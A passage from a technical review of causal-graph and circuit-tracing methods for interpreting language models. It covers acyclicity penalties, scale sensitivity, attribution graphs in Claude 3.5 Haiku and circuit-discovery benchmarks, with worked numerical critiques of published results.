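(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ ‖W‖₁, subject to h(W) = 0

where each of the n rows of X holds the feature values for one observation. The first term is the squared error when each feature is predicted from its parents. The second adds up the absolute weights, which pushes weak arrows to zero. The condition h(W) = 0 rules out loops. Without it, two correlated features could each serve as a parent of the other.

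Searching through all loop-free graphs soon becomes impossible, because their number grows faster than exponentially with the number of features. Zheng and colleagues avoid the search with a smooth function that is zero only when the graph has no loops:

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here d is the number of features, and W∘W is W with every weight squared, so that positive and negative weights can't cancel. The diagonal of the k-th power of W∘W sums over all routes of k arrows that return to their starting point. The matrix exponential combines all the powers, giving less weight to longer loops, and the trace (tr) sums the diagonal. If two features have arrows of weight 0.5 in both directions, h is about 0.063, and removing either arrow makes h zero.

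Because h is smooth, a standard optimiser can reduce it together with the prediction error. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, use a different function for the same purpose:

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

This version requires a number s larger than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of W∘W. With s = 1, the two-arrow loop scores about 0.065. Bello and colleagues report that their function detects long loops better and runs about ten times faster.

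An acyclicity penalty ensures that the learned graph has no loops, but it does not make the arrows causal, since some loop-free graph will fit almost any table of correlated features. Interpreting the arrows as causal requires further assumptions, including one that Bello and colleagues state, that the noise terms are independent. This assumption fails whenever something outside the table affects two of the features.

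### When the units decide the direction

In the earlier example where z₂ equals z₁ plus noise, ordinary Gaussian data fit an arrow in either direction. Least squares chooses a direction anyway. For an arrow from one variable to another, the total error is the variance of the first plus the part of the second's variance that the first does not explain. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, the errors are:

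| Data | Error for z₁ → z₂ | Error for z₂ → z₁ | Direction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | z₁ → z₂ |
| z₁ multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | z₂ → z₁ |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Tie |

Changing the units of z₁ reverses the arrow, although nothing about the system has changed.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, argue that methods such as NOTEARS (Zheng and colleagues) succeed on simulated data largely because variance tends to rise along the causal order. In a typical simulation, this happens because each variable accumulates variance from its ancestors. They measured the share of directed paths whose first variable has lower variance than the last. This share averaged above 0.94 in their simulations but was 0.57 in a real protein-signalling dataset, where 0.5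 would be expected by chance. A simple baseline that sorts variables by variance and regresses each on those before it did about as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS became far less accurate.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, accept that rescaling hurts but dispute the explanation. They constructed a three-variable example in which variance rises at every step of the causal order, yet the wrong graph still gets a better least-squares score. They argue that the underlying problem is unequal noise variances, because least squares is guaranteed to work only when they are nearly equal. Rescaling destroys that near-equality. In simulated graphs with 50 variables, it made the largest noise variance about 2,079 times the smallest.

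*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) reports that on data with altered scales, the linear versions of NOTEARS and DAGMA do worse than two much older methods, PC and GES. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for Gaussian models by replacing least squares with a likelihood score and a suitable sparsity penalty, so that rescaling no longer changes the graph. But this score identifies the sparsest graph that fits only up to Markov equivalence, so for two correlated features it correctly leaves both directions possible.

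Scale is a particular problem for language model features because their units are arbitrary. Even the stronger recovery theorems determine variables only up to order and scale, so they don't fix the scale that least squares uses to direct the arrows. A developer can rescale the features and fit the graph again, and if an arrow reverses, its direction depended on the units.

### Arrows between tokens and within a token

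Text has an order, which can settle the direction of some arrows. Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, fit two kinds of arrow to time-series data at once, those from earlier times and those between variables at the same time. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use a similar model for hidden features of a language model:

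x_t = A z_t

z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_(t−τ) + M z_t + ε_t

Here x_t is the activation at one layer and token t, z_t is the list of hidden features, and A mixes the features into the activation. The matrix B_τ holds the effects of features τ tokens earlier, M holds the effects between features at the same token, and ε_t is noise. The effects in B_τ always run from earlier tokens to later ones, so only M could contain loops.

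The method learns the features and the graph together. A linear encoder estimates the features, a linear decoder rebuilds the activation, and the noise estimate is whatever B and M fail to predict:

ε̂_t = ẑ_t − M ẑ_t − Σ_τ B_τ ẑ_(t−τ)

Training minimises the sum of three parts:

‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + α ‖ε̂_t‖₁ + β (Σ_τ ‖B_τ‖₁ + ‖M‖₁)

The first is the reconstruction error. The second treats the noise terms as independent variables with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian. Song and colleagues avoid Gaussian noise because it would look the same after a rotation. The third removes unnecessary arrows.

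This loss has no acyclicity penalty. In a synthetic test, Song and colleagues instead forced M to be lower-triangular, so each feature could depend only on lower-numbered features at the same token. The encoder can learn the features in any order, so this constraint rules out loops without excluding any loop-free graph.

Their identifiability result adapts an earlier theorem to linear mixing and linear effects. It makes four main assumptions:

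- The features have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere, given the past.
- Changes in the past alter that density in sufficiently many different ways.
- The links are sparse enough that no feature has a neighbour that is also linked to all its other neighbours. (Two features are neighbours if they remain dependent when all the others are known.)
- Two features linked at the same token do not have exactly the same parents at earlier tokens.

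If the first three hold and the fitted model reproduces the data with as few links as possible, the features are identifiable up to order and scale. The fourth makes the causal graph identifiable too.

### What the experiments on Pythia support

On synthetic data that followed the linear model, the method reached an MCC of about 0.9 for up to 1,024 features. Two earlier methods handled far fewer. IDOL, which allows nonlinear effects, ran out of memory above 200 features, and iCITRIS failed beyond 16. However, the MCC measures how well the method recovers the features, not the arrows between them. Song and colleagues compare the estimated arrows with the true ones only in a test with three features.

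They then trained the model on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 50 million tokens of text and allowing for effects from up to 20 tokens earlier. Their main examples use 3,072 features, but Pythia's activations have 768 dimensions. Their recovery theorem, like the earlier ones, assumes an invertible map, so it does not cover these examples.

Song and colleagues reply that the map is effectively invertible if only a few features are active at once, and they cite results on sparse dictionaries. Such sparsity conflicts with their first assumption, because a feature that is exactly zero most of the time does not have a smooth density that is positive everywhere. They also trained a version with 768 features, but it was less stable, and they based their case studies on the larger versions.

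To test whether the method finds known relations, the researchers chose three kinds of text with obvious patterns. In legal documents, for instance, "APPEALS" often comes near the beginning and "AFFIRMED" near the end. They divided the coefficient in B for the two matching features by the standard deviation of all entries in B. For comparison, they fitted a regression to the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

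| Text | Song and colleagues' method | Sparse autoencoder plus regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The gap partly reflects the sparsity penalty. If one entry in 400 is nonzero and all the nonzero entries are equal, the standard deviation is about a twentieth of their value, so each of them scores about 20 whether or not the relation is correct. The regression, as described, has no such penalty, so its many small coefficients raise the standard deviation. A fairer comparison would use an equally sparse regression and count how often each method gives unrelated pairs a high score.

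The best-known example is an arrow from an "appeals" feature to an "affirmed" feature. Other arrows run from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them, and from months to full dates. These patterns are sensible, but the names of the features are inconsistent. Feature 1657 stands for official words such as "senate" in one table and for tags such as "UTF-8" in another. Feature 2592 stands for court locations, "research", "magazine" or "module", depending on the example. Song and colleagues warn that interpretations may vary between cases. If they do, an arrow between two numbered features does not correspond to a single relation between concepts.

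The directions of the same-token arrows are also doubtful. With a lower-triangular M, the equation allows arrows only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered features, but all eight directed examples in the paper run the other way. Either the researchers used a different constraint on Pythia, or the listed directions are reversed.

None of these experiments changed one feature inside Pythia to see whether another responded. Song's later post, *Understanding Language Models 1*, sets a stricter standard, where an arrow in a feature circuit means that interventions have validated the influence.

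### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, do report a score based on interventions. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and three sets of reasoning questions: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each set, they:

1. ran 300 questions through the model and averaged the layer 12 activations over all tokens in each question;
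2. trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, of which 13 are active for each question;
3. kept the 64 most frequently active features;
4. fitted a linear graph with a sparsity penalty and an acyclicity penalty.

The paper calls the acyclicity penalty DAGMA, but its formula is the trace-exponential one from NOTEARS. The graphs contain between 226 and 260 arrows. Averaging over tokens discards their order, so the data cannot show which concept came first within a question, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to trace stepwise reasoning.

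The Causal Fidelity Score compares features that have many outgoing arrows with randomly chosen ones. Let C be the table of feature values, with one row per question, and let D_i be the set of features that feature i points to with a weight above 0.01. The effect of switching off feature i is

Δ_i = average over j in D_i of ‖[CW]_j with c_i = 0 − [CW]_j‖₁

The score pairs 20 features with many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones and averages the ratio

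min( Δ_selected / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10 )

A score of 1 is supposed to represent chance. The graphs averaged 5.65, compared with 3.38 when the researchers selected features by variance and 2.48 when they selected them by activation size.

But CW is the fitted model's prediction, not GPT-2's output. The model is linear, so setting feature i to zero changes its prediction for feature j by c_i w_ij. Anyone with the recorded features and fitted weights can calculate every Δ_i without running GPT-2. The score therefore measures properties of the fitted graph, and a graph unrelated to GPT-2's computation could also score well.

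For example, suppose a selected feature has an activation of 2 on one question and a single outgoing arrow of weight 0.3. Switching it off changes the prediction by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the random feature has no outgoing arrows, its effect is 0, which the formula replaces with 0.001. The ratio is then 0.6 / 0.001 = 600, which the cap reduces to 10. If half of the pairs hit the cap and the other half had a ratio of 1, the score would be 5.5, close to the reported figure.

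Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap because random features often have no outgoing arrows. They conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound and suggest choosing random features with at least one arrow. This would be an improvement, but it could easily lower the score by removing the comparisons that now receive a 10 almost automatically.

Their random baseline, 1.03 on all three datasets, is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows, a quarter of random pairs would compare a feature with outgoing arrows to one with none. Nearly all of those pairs would reach the cap, which alone would bring the average to about 2.5.

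LogiQA has the highest score, which Meherab and colleagues attribute to its cleaner deductive structure. But they also report prompt lengths near zero for this dataset, because it stores the context of each question in a separate field. If GPT-2 read only those prompts, it had almost no text to reason from, so deductive structure may not explain the score.

Small p-values don't help with any of this, since they show only that the score differs reliably between ways of selecting features. Testing the graph would require switching off a feature inside GPT-2, letting the later layers recompute, and measuring what changes.

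### Why arrows within a layer are not steps in the computation

Even a perfect fit would leave a more basic problem, which follows from the order in which a transformer computes. Each layer works from the activations of the layer before it, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes, and this determines which features can affect which:

| Changed feature | Other feature | Possible effect? |
|---|---|---|
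| Layer 12, token t | Layer 12, token t | No. The network computes both as parts of one vector |
| Layer 12, an earlier token | Layer 12, token t | No, if the text is fixed. Attention carries the change only into layer 13 and above |
| Layer 12, token t or earlier | Layer 13 or above, token t | Yes |
| Layer 12, token t | Any layer, at a later token that the model generates | Yes, if the change alters the generated text |

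The first row covers Song and colleagues' same-token arrows. An arrow in M implies that raising one feature would change another at the same layer and token, but the network has no step that computes one from the other. Adding the first feature's direction might still change the second feature's measured value, but only because the encoder's readings of the two features overlap.

The second row applies to the arrows in B. Changing the "appeals" feature at one layer while the text stays fixed does not change the "affirmed" feature at that layer. The first feature could still affect the second through generated text, as in the last row, but Song and colleagues recorded activations on existing text. A court had written the word "AFFIRMED" in those documents, so Pythia's earlier representation of "appeals" did not cause it to appear.

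An arrow in B is closer to Granger causality, which means that the past of one series helps to predict another. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) notes that Pearl places this on the lowest rung of his ladder of causation, association. B also has the same coefficients for every text, whereas the attention weights between tokens depend on the text.

Causal Concept Graphs have the same problem as M, because all 64 features come from layer 12 and averaging over tokens does not create a path between them.

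### Common causes in earlier layers

Features in the same layer can be correlated even if they don't affect each other, largely because the network computes them all from the same earlier activations, which come from the same text. Such common causes are normal within a layer, but structure-learning methods that assume independent noise treat them as a special complication.

Suppose that weapon words, detected at layer 5, have a value u with variance 1. At layer 12, the estimate of harm is u plus other influences with variance 0.25, and the tendency to refuse is u plus separate influences with variance 1. Neither affects the other. Their variances are 1.25 and 2, and their covariance is 1. Least squares then compares

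harm → refusal: 1.25 + (2 − 1/1.25) = 2.45

refusal → harm: 2 + (1.25 − 1/2) = 2.75

and draws an arrow from harm to refusal with a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8. This looks like the influence chain that the developer hoped to find. But raising the estimate of harm by 1 at layer 12 would leave the tendency to refuse at that layer unchanged, not raise it by 0.8. More data would only estimate the 0.8 more precisely. The direction is an accident of scale too, since the feature with more unrelated variation becomes the apparent effect.

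Adding u to the table would help in this example, because harm and refusal are independent once u is known. In a real network, the developer would have to include every relevant feature from the earlier layers, and would not know when the list was complete.

The fitted arrows still describe regularities in the data, as the model represents them at that layer. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim about its own graphs, in which a co-occurrence arrow shows that two concepts recur together but not how they are related. Such a graph can help a developer plan experiments, because it shows which concepts the prompts need to vary separately.

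But the graph can change with the prompts even when the network stays the same. Meherab and colleagues obtained a fairly flat graph for ARC-Challenge, one with prominent hubs for StrategyQA and a more chain-like one for LogiQA, all from the same frozen GPT-2. They trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so the three graphs do not share a set of features.

### Correlations between layers, tested in the network

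Arrows from one layer to the next at least point in a direction that the network's computation allows. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They connected sparse autoencoder features in adjacent layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. After removing features that are active in many unrelated texts, they looked for connected groups, such as one for China and one for capital cities.

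Unlike Meherab and colleagues, they then intervened during the model's forward pass. They switched off the group for the country in the question and amplified the group for another country. Amplifying the Nigeria group, for example, could make the model answer "Abuja" when asked for the capital of China. These swaps gave the intended answer 96% of the time for facts about countries, 75% for word translation and 48% for changes to verbs, such as forming the past tense.

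This is good evidence that many of the groups influence the answer in the expected way. It does not confirm the individual arrows, because the researchers changed whole groups at once, across many layers. Most of the groups for specific countries and words also begin in the first layer. Since each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, a correlation above 0.9 between neighbouring layers may show only that the same information was still there one layer later.

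## Tracing a graph through the network's own computation

Researchers can avoid several problems with fitted arrows by taking the arrows from the network's computation instead of from its data. An arrow from A to B then measures how much A changes B, or changes the output through B, when the network processes a given prompt or set of prompts. The arrow's direction is known because the network computes A before B.

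Tracing also avoids false edges between variables that merely share a common cause. In the earlier example, the traced graph has edges from weapon words to harm and to refusal, but none between harm and refusal.

### Patching one edge at a time

Path patching already measures a single edge, by passing a changed value to one chosen receiver. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a whole circuit with ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher chooses a normal prompt, a corrupted prompt and a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of two answers. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

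1. Take an edge and replace the value it carries with its value from the corrupted run.
2. Delete the edge if the output measure changes by less than a threshold τ.
3. Otherwise keep the edge, and go on to test the edges that feed its source.

Each test requires its own forward pass, which is slow in a large network. The result also depends on the threshold and on the order of testing. If either of two edges could carry the same information, ACDC drops whichever it tests first, because deleting that edge changes nothing, and keeps the other, which is now the only one carrying the information.

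As with any patching result, the circuit applies only to the contrast between the two prompts. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, this research has largely been confined to a few standard tasks because well-matched prompt pairs are hard to write.

### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let m be the output measure and a the activation of some component:

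effect of patching ≈ ∇m(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇m gives the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation a moves slightly from its normal value. Multiplying it by the full difference in a between the two runs assumes this rate stays constant. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same formula to the value each edge carries.

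The estimate can be badly wrong when the response is nonlinear. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1), where a is 0 in the normal run and 3 in the corrupted one. Patching raises m from 0 to 2. But m is flat around a = 0, so the gradient there is zero, and so is the estimated effect.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. With ten equally spaced points from 3 down to 0.3, the gradient is 1 at seven of them and 0 at the other three, so the average gradient is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

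*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with real patching in the small model Pythia-70M. The single-gradient estimate was accurate for most of the network but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. Neither method shows what would happen if several components changed together, because each score estimates the effect of changing one component alone.

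### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to build circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of whole attention heads and MLPs. They rewrote each activation in Pythia-70M as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error term, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They also treated the error as a node, so the rewritten network computes exactly what the original does. They then estimated the effect of every node and edge on the output and discarded those with weak effects.

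Their test case was grammar. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose "does" to match the athlete, not "do" to match the managers. They measured how much of this ability a circuit C retains when every node outside it takes its average value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas a circuit of ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison is biased toward the features, because one error node can hold a whole vector of unexplained information. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped severely.

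Raising the threshold until 86 nodes remained gave a circuit small enough to interpret by hand. The nodes form two pathways. In one, the model detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. In the other, features that detect clause boundaries help carry the same information to the end of the clause. The circuit is sensible, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depends on nodes that nobody interpreted.

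Marks and colleagues also tested whether such a circuit could reveal an unintended cue. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, this raised accuracy for profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered the classifier's agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. A developer could use the same method to look for demographic features behind a rise in refusals. The experiment supports the choice of nodes more than the edges, because the researchers switched off features without checking the connections between them.

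### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In these circuits, the influence of one feature on another still has to pass through MLPs, where its size depends on what else is active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses its few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one:

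ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, and a(ℓ′) lists the feature activations at layer ℓ′. Training minimises the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024.

The replacement model is the network with transcoders in place of its MLPs. On a set of prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model predicted the same next token only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, called a local replacement model, for each prompt. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoders' prediction of it, as an error node that influences later nodes but has no inputs. They also hold the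 attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

With these corrections, the local model reproduces the original activations and output exactly. This match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism, because the error nodes would produce it even if the transcoder were useless.

Fixing attention makes every direct route between two features linear, so their contributions add up. An attention head first calculates how strongly to draw on each earlier token, which is a nonlinear step. It then copies information from those tokens, which is linear once the strengths are fixed. Because the strengths are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens.

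The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t, summed over ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s(ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, J(ℓ) carries that vector through attention and the residual stream to the target, and e_t is the direction that t reads. Suppose s has an activation of 2 and writes at two layers, and t reads 0.3 per unit of activation from one and 0.1 from the other. The edge weight is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

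Suppose the edge from s to t has a weight of 0.8 and the other edges into t add up to 0.7, so t's total input is 1.5. With an activation threshold of 1, t is active. Removing s would cut the input to 0.7, which is below the threshold, so t's activation would fall from 1.5 to 0. The edge weight is therefore the source's exact contribution to the target's input, but removing the source can change the target's activation by a different amount.

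Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every weight and rescale the inputs of each node to sum to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the influence along routes of every length is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

If a feature for Dallas supplies 60% of the input to a feature for Texas, and the Texas feature supplies half the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", then the route from Dallas through Texas has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on the "Austin" feature. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, two routes that cancel each other both count as influential.

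Researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes" and name them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work.

### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

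The attribution graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features, then tested them by intervening in the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values.

| Intervention | Result |
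|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives completions that are not capitals |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping in these features provides the strongest evidence for the chain, because the original prompt still mentions Dallas and a model relying only on the memorised link would still have answered "Austin".

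The swap shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much of the normal preference for "Austin" depends on them. A researcher could measure that share by inhibiting the Dallas features while restoring the Texas features to their normal values, then checking how much of the preference returns. The results also depend on the strength of the interventions. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output meaningfully, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

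Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. In these tests, the researchers clamp the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at values calculated in advance, and keep attention fixed. Any direct effect within that range follows from the same linear arithmetic as the edge weight, so only indirect effects and effects in later layers can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

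### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and present their case studies as successes that reveal only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

Two scores measure how much the graph relies on error nodes. Completeness is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. It is stricter because the losses to error nodes compound along a chain. If each node in a chain of five drew 10% of its input from error nodes, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the chain's influence would trace back to the prompt.

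For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders that write to only one layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.902 and 0.617 over 100 prompts, using a new rule for choosing which features are active. About 38% of the influence on the output in those graphs still starts at error nodes. Pruning hides more of the computation; in a graph for another prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

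To check the edges more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, removed every feature one at a time, and measured the changes in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. In a broader test, they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the models diverged further in later layers. A chain that spans many layers therefore needs direct tests of its later links.

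The method has had mixed results on refusal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found general "harmful request" features that receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. These general features often activate on the line breaks after the user's request, which resembles a link in the chain that the developer of a refusal vector wants to verify. But Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal of a malware request written in scrambled text back to its origin, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

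A graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even if their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features that are on by default. If a steering vector increased refusals by switching off a feature that normally suppresses them, that feature would be missing from the graph of the steered run. Comparing the graph with one from an unsteered run would help find it.

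Attention is the largest omission from the attribution graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label of the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

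Attention scores depend on pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, so a fuller graph would have to assign influence to pairs. Ameisen and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows quadratically. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, lists a follow-up on this problem called *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*.

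Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs for models with public weights, using software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also accepts images. Larger models still require a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. Long graphs also use a lot of memory, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features.

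### Scoring discovery methods on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods that find circuits among attention heads and MLPs. For one test, the researchers trained a small model to implement a circuit they had chosen, so the correct edges are known. They scored each method on how well it ranks those edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

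Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so circuits were scored on faithfulness instead. Faithfulness was measured for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the score is its average distance from 1. A score of 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. In the table, the names task asks who received the apple in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the science task uses easy school questions.

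| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower) | Science, Llama-3.1 8B (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP, corrupted-prompt values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
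| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit and poorly on Qwen, which is surprising because the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are missing.

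The two kinds of test also rank the methods differently. Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the ordinary models but scored below plain EAP on the known circuit. EAP with average values came second on the known circuit but far behind on GPT-2. One reason is that the faithfulness test fills in missing edges with values from a corrupted prompt, which favours circuits found in the same way. The known circuit covers only one task in one small model, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat a good faithfulness score as proof that a method has found the right edges.

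The benchmark's second measure is how well a circuit performs the task, and some circuits outperform the full model because they omit components that hurt performance. Distance from the model's own behaviour is more relevant to verification, since a developer wants to know what the model does, including its mistakes.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition on circuits that three teams entered. Combining several scoring methods, or keeping only edges whose effect had the same sign across resampled data, generally matched or slightly improved on the earlier results. Filtering edges by sign was not reliable everywhere. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, it gave a distance of 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain EAP.

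One entry scored whole paths from input to output, which are closer to an influence chain than a list of separate edges is. On the names task, it reached 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen, which is not far from random.

### Influence between latent reasoning steps

Some experimental models reason through a series of activations instead of written words. In Coconut, the model's final activation becomes its next input without first being turned into a token. CODI trains a model to reason this way by matching its internal states to those of a model that writes out its steps. Each latent step is a variable that researchers can overwrite, and they know the order of the steps.

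Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied six-step versions of both designs, built on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They set one step to zero, let the later steps recompute, and checked whether the answer changed. For several models, the answer changed in 10% to 20% or more of cases on school mathematics problems. On commonsense questions, the rate was mostly below 10%.

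They then measured how a change at step t affects the answer that the model would give if it stopped at a later step s:

W(t,s) = average of KL(p_s ‖ p_s after zeroing step t)

Here p_s is the model's probability distribution over answer tokens at step s, and KL measures how much two distributions differ, with zero meaning they are the same. When models wrote out their reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next. In the latent models, many of the strongest influences skipped steps, and in Coconut they often ran from an early step straight to the last.

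Li and colleagues interpret these skips as influence that bypasses the steps in between. But W measures a total effect, so a strict chain from step 1 to step 6 could also produce a large W(1,6). Demonstrating a bypass would require changing step 1 while holding steps 2 to 5 at their original values. Also, a latent step may never normally be zero, so patching in a step from another problem would be a more realistic test.

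### When the dictionary or the prompt changes

The meaning of a traced edge depends on the variables it connects. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features with single-layer transcoders, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but can hide real steps. In the single-layer version, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. The number of links in a chain therefore depends partly on the choice of transcoder.

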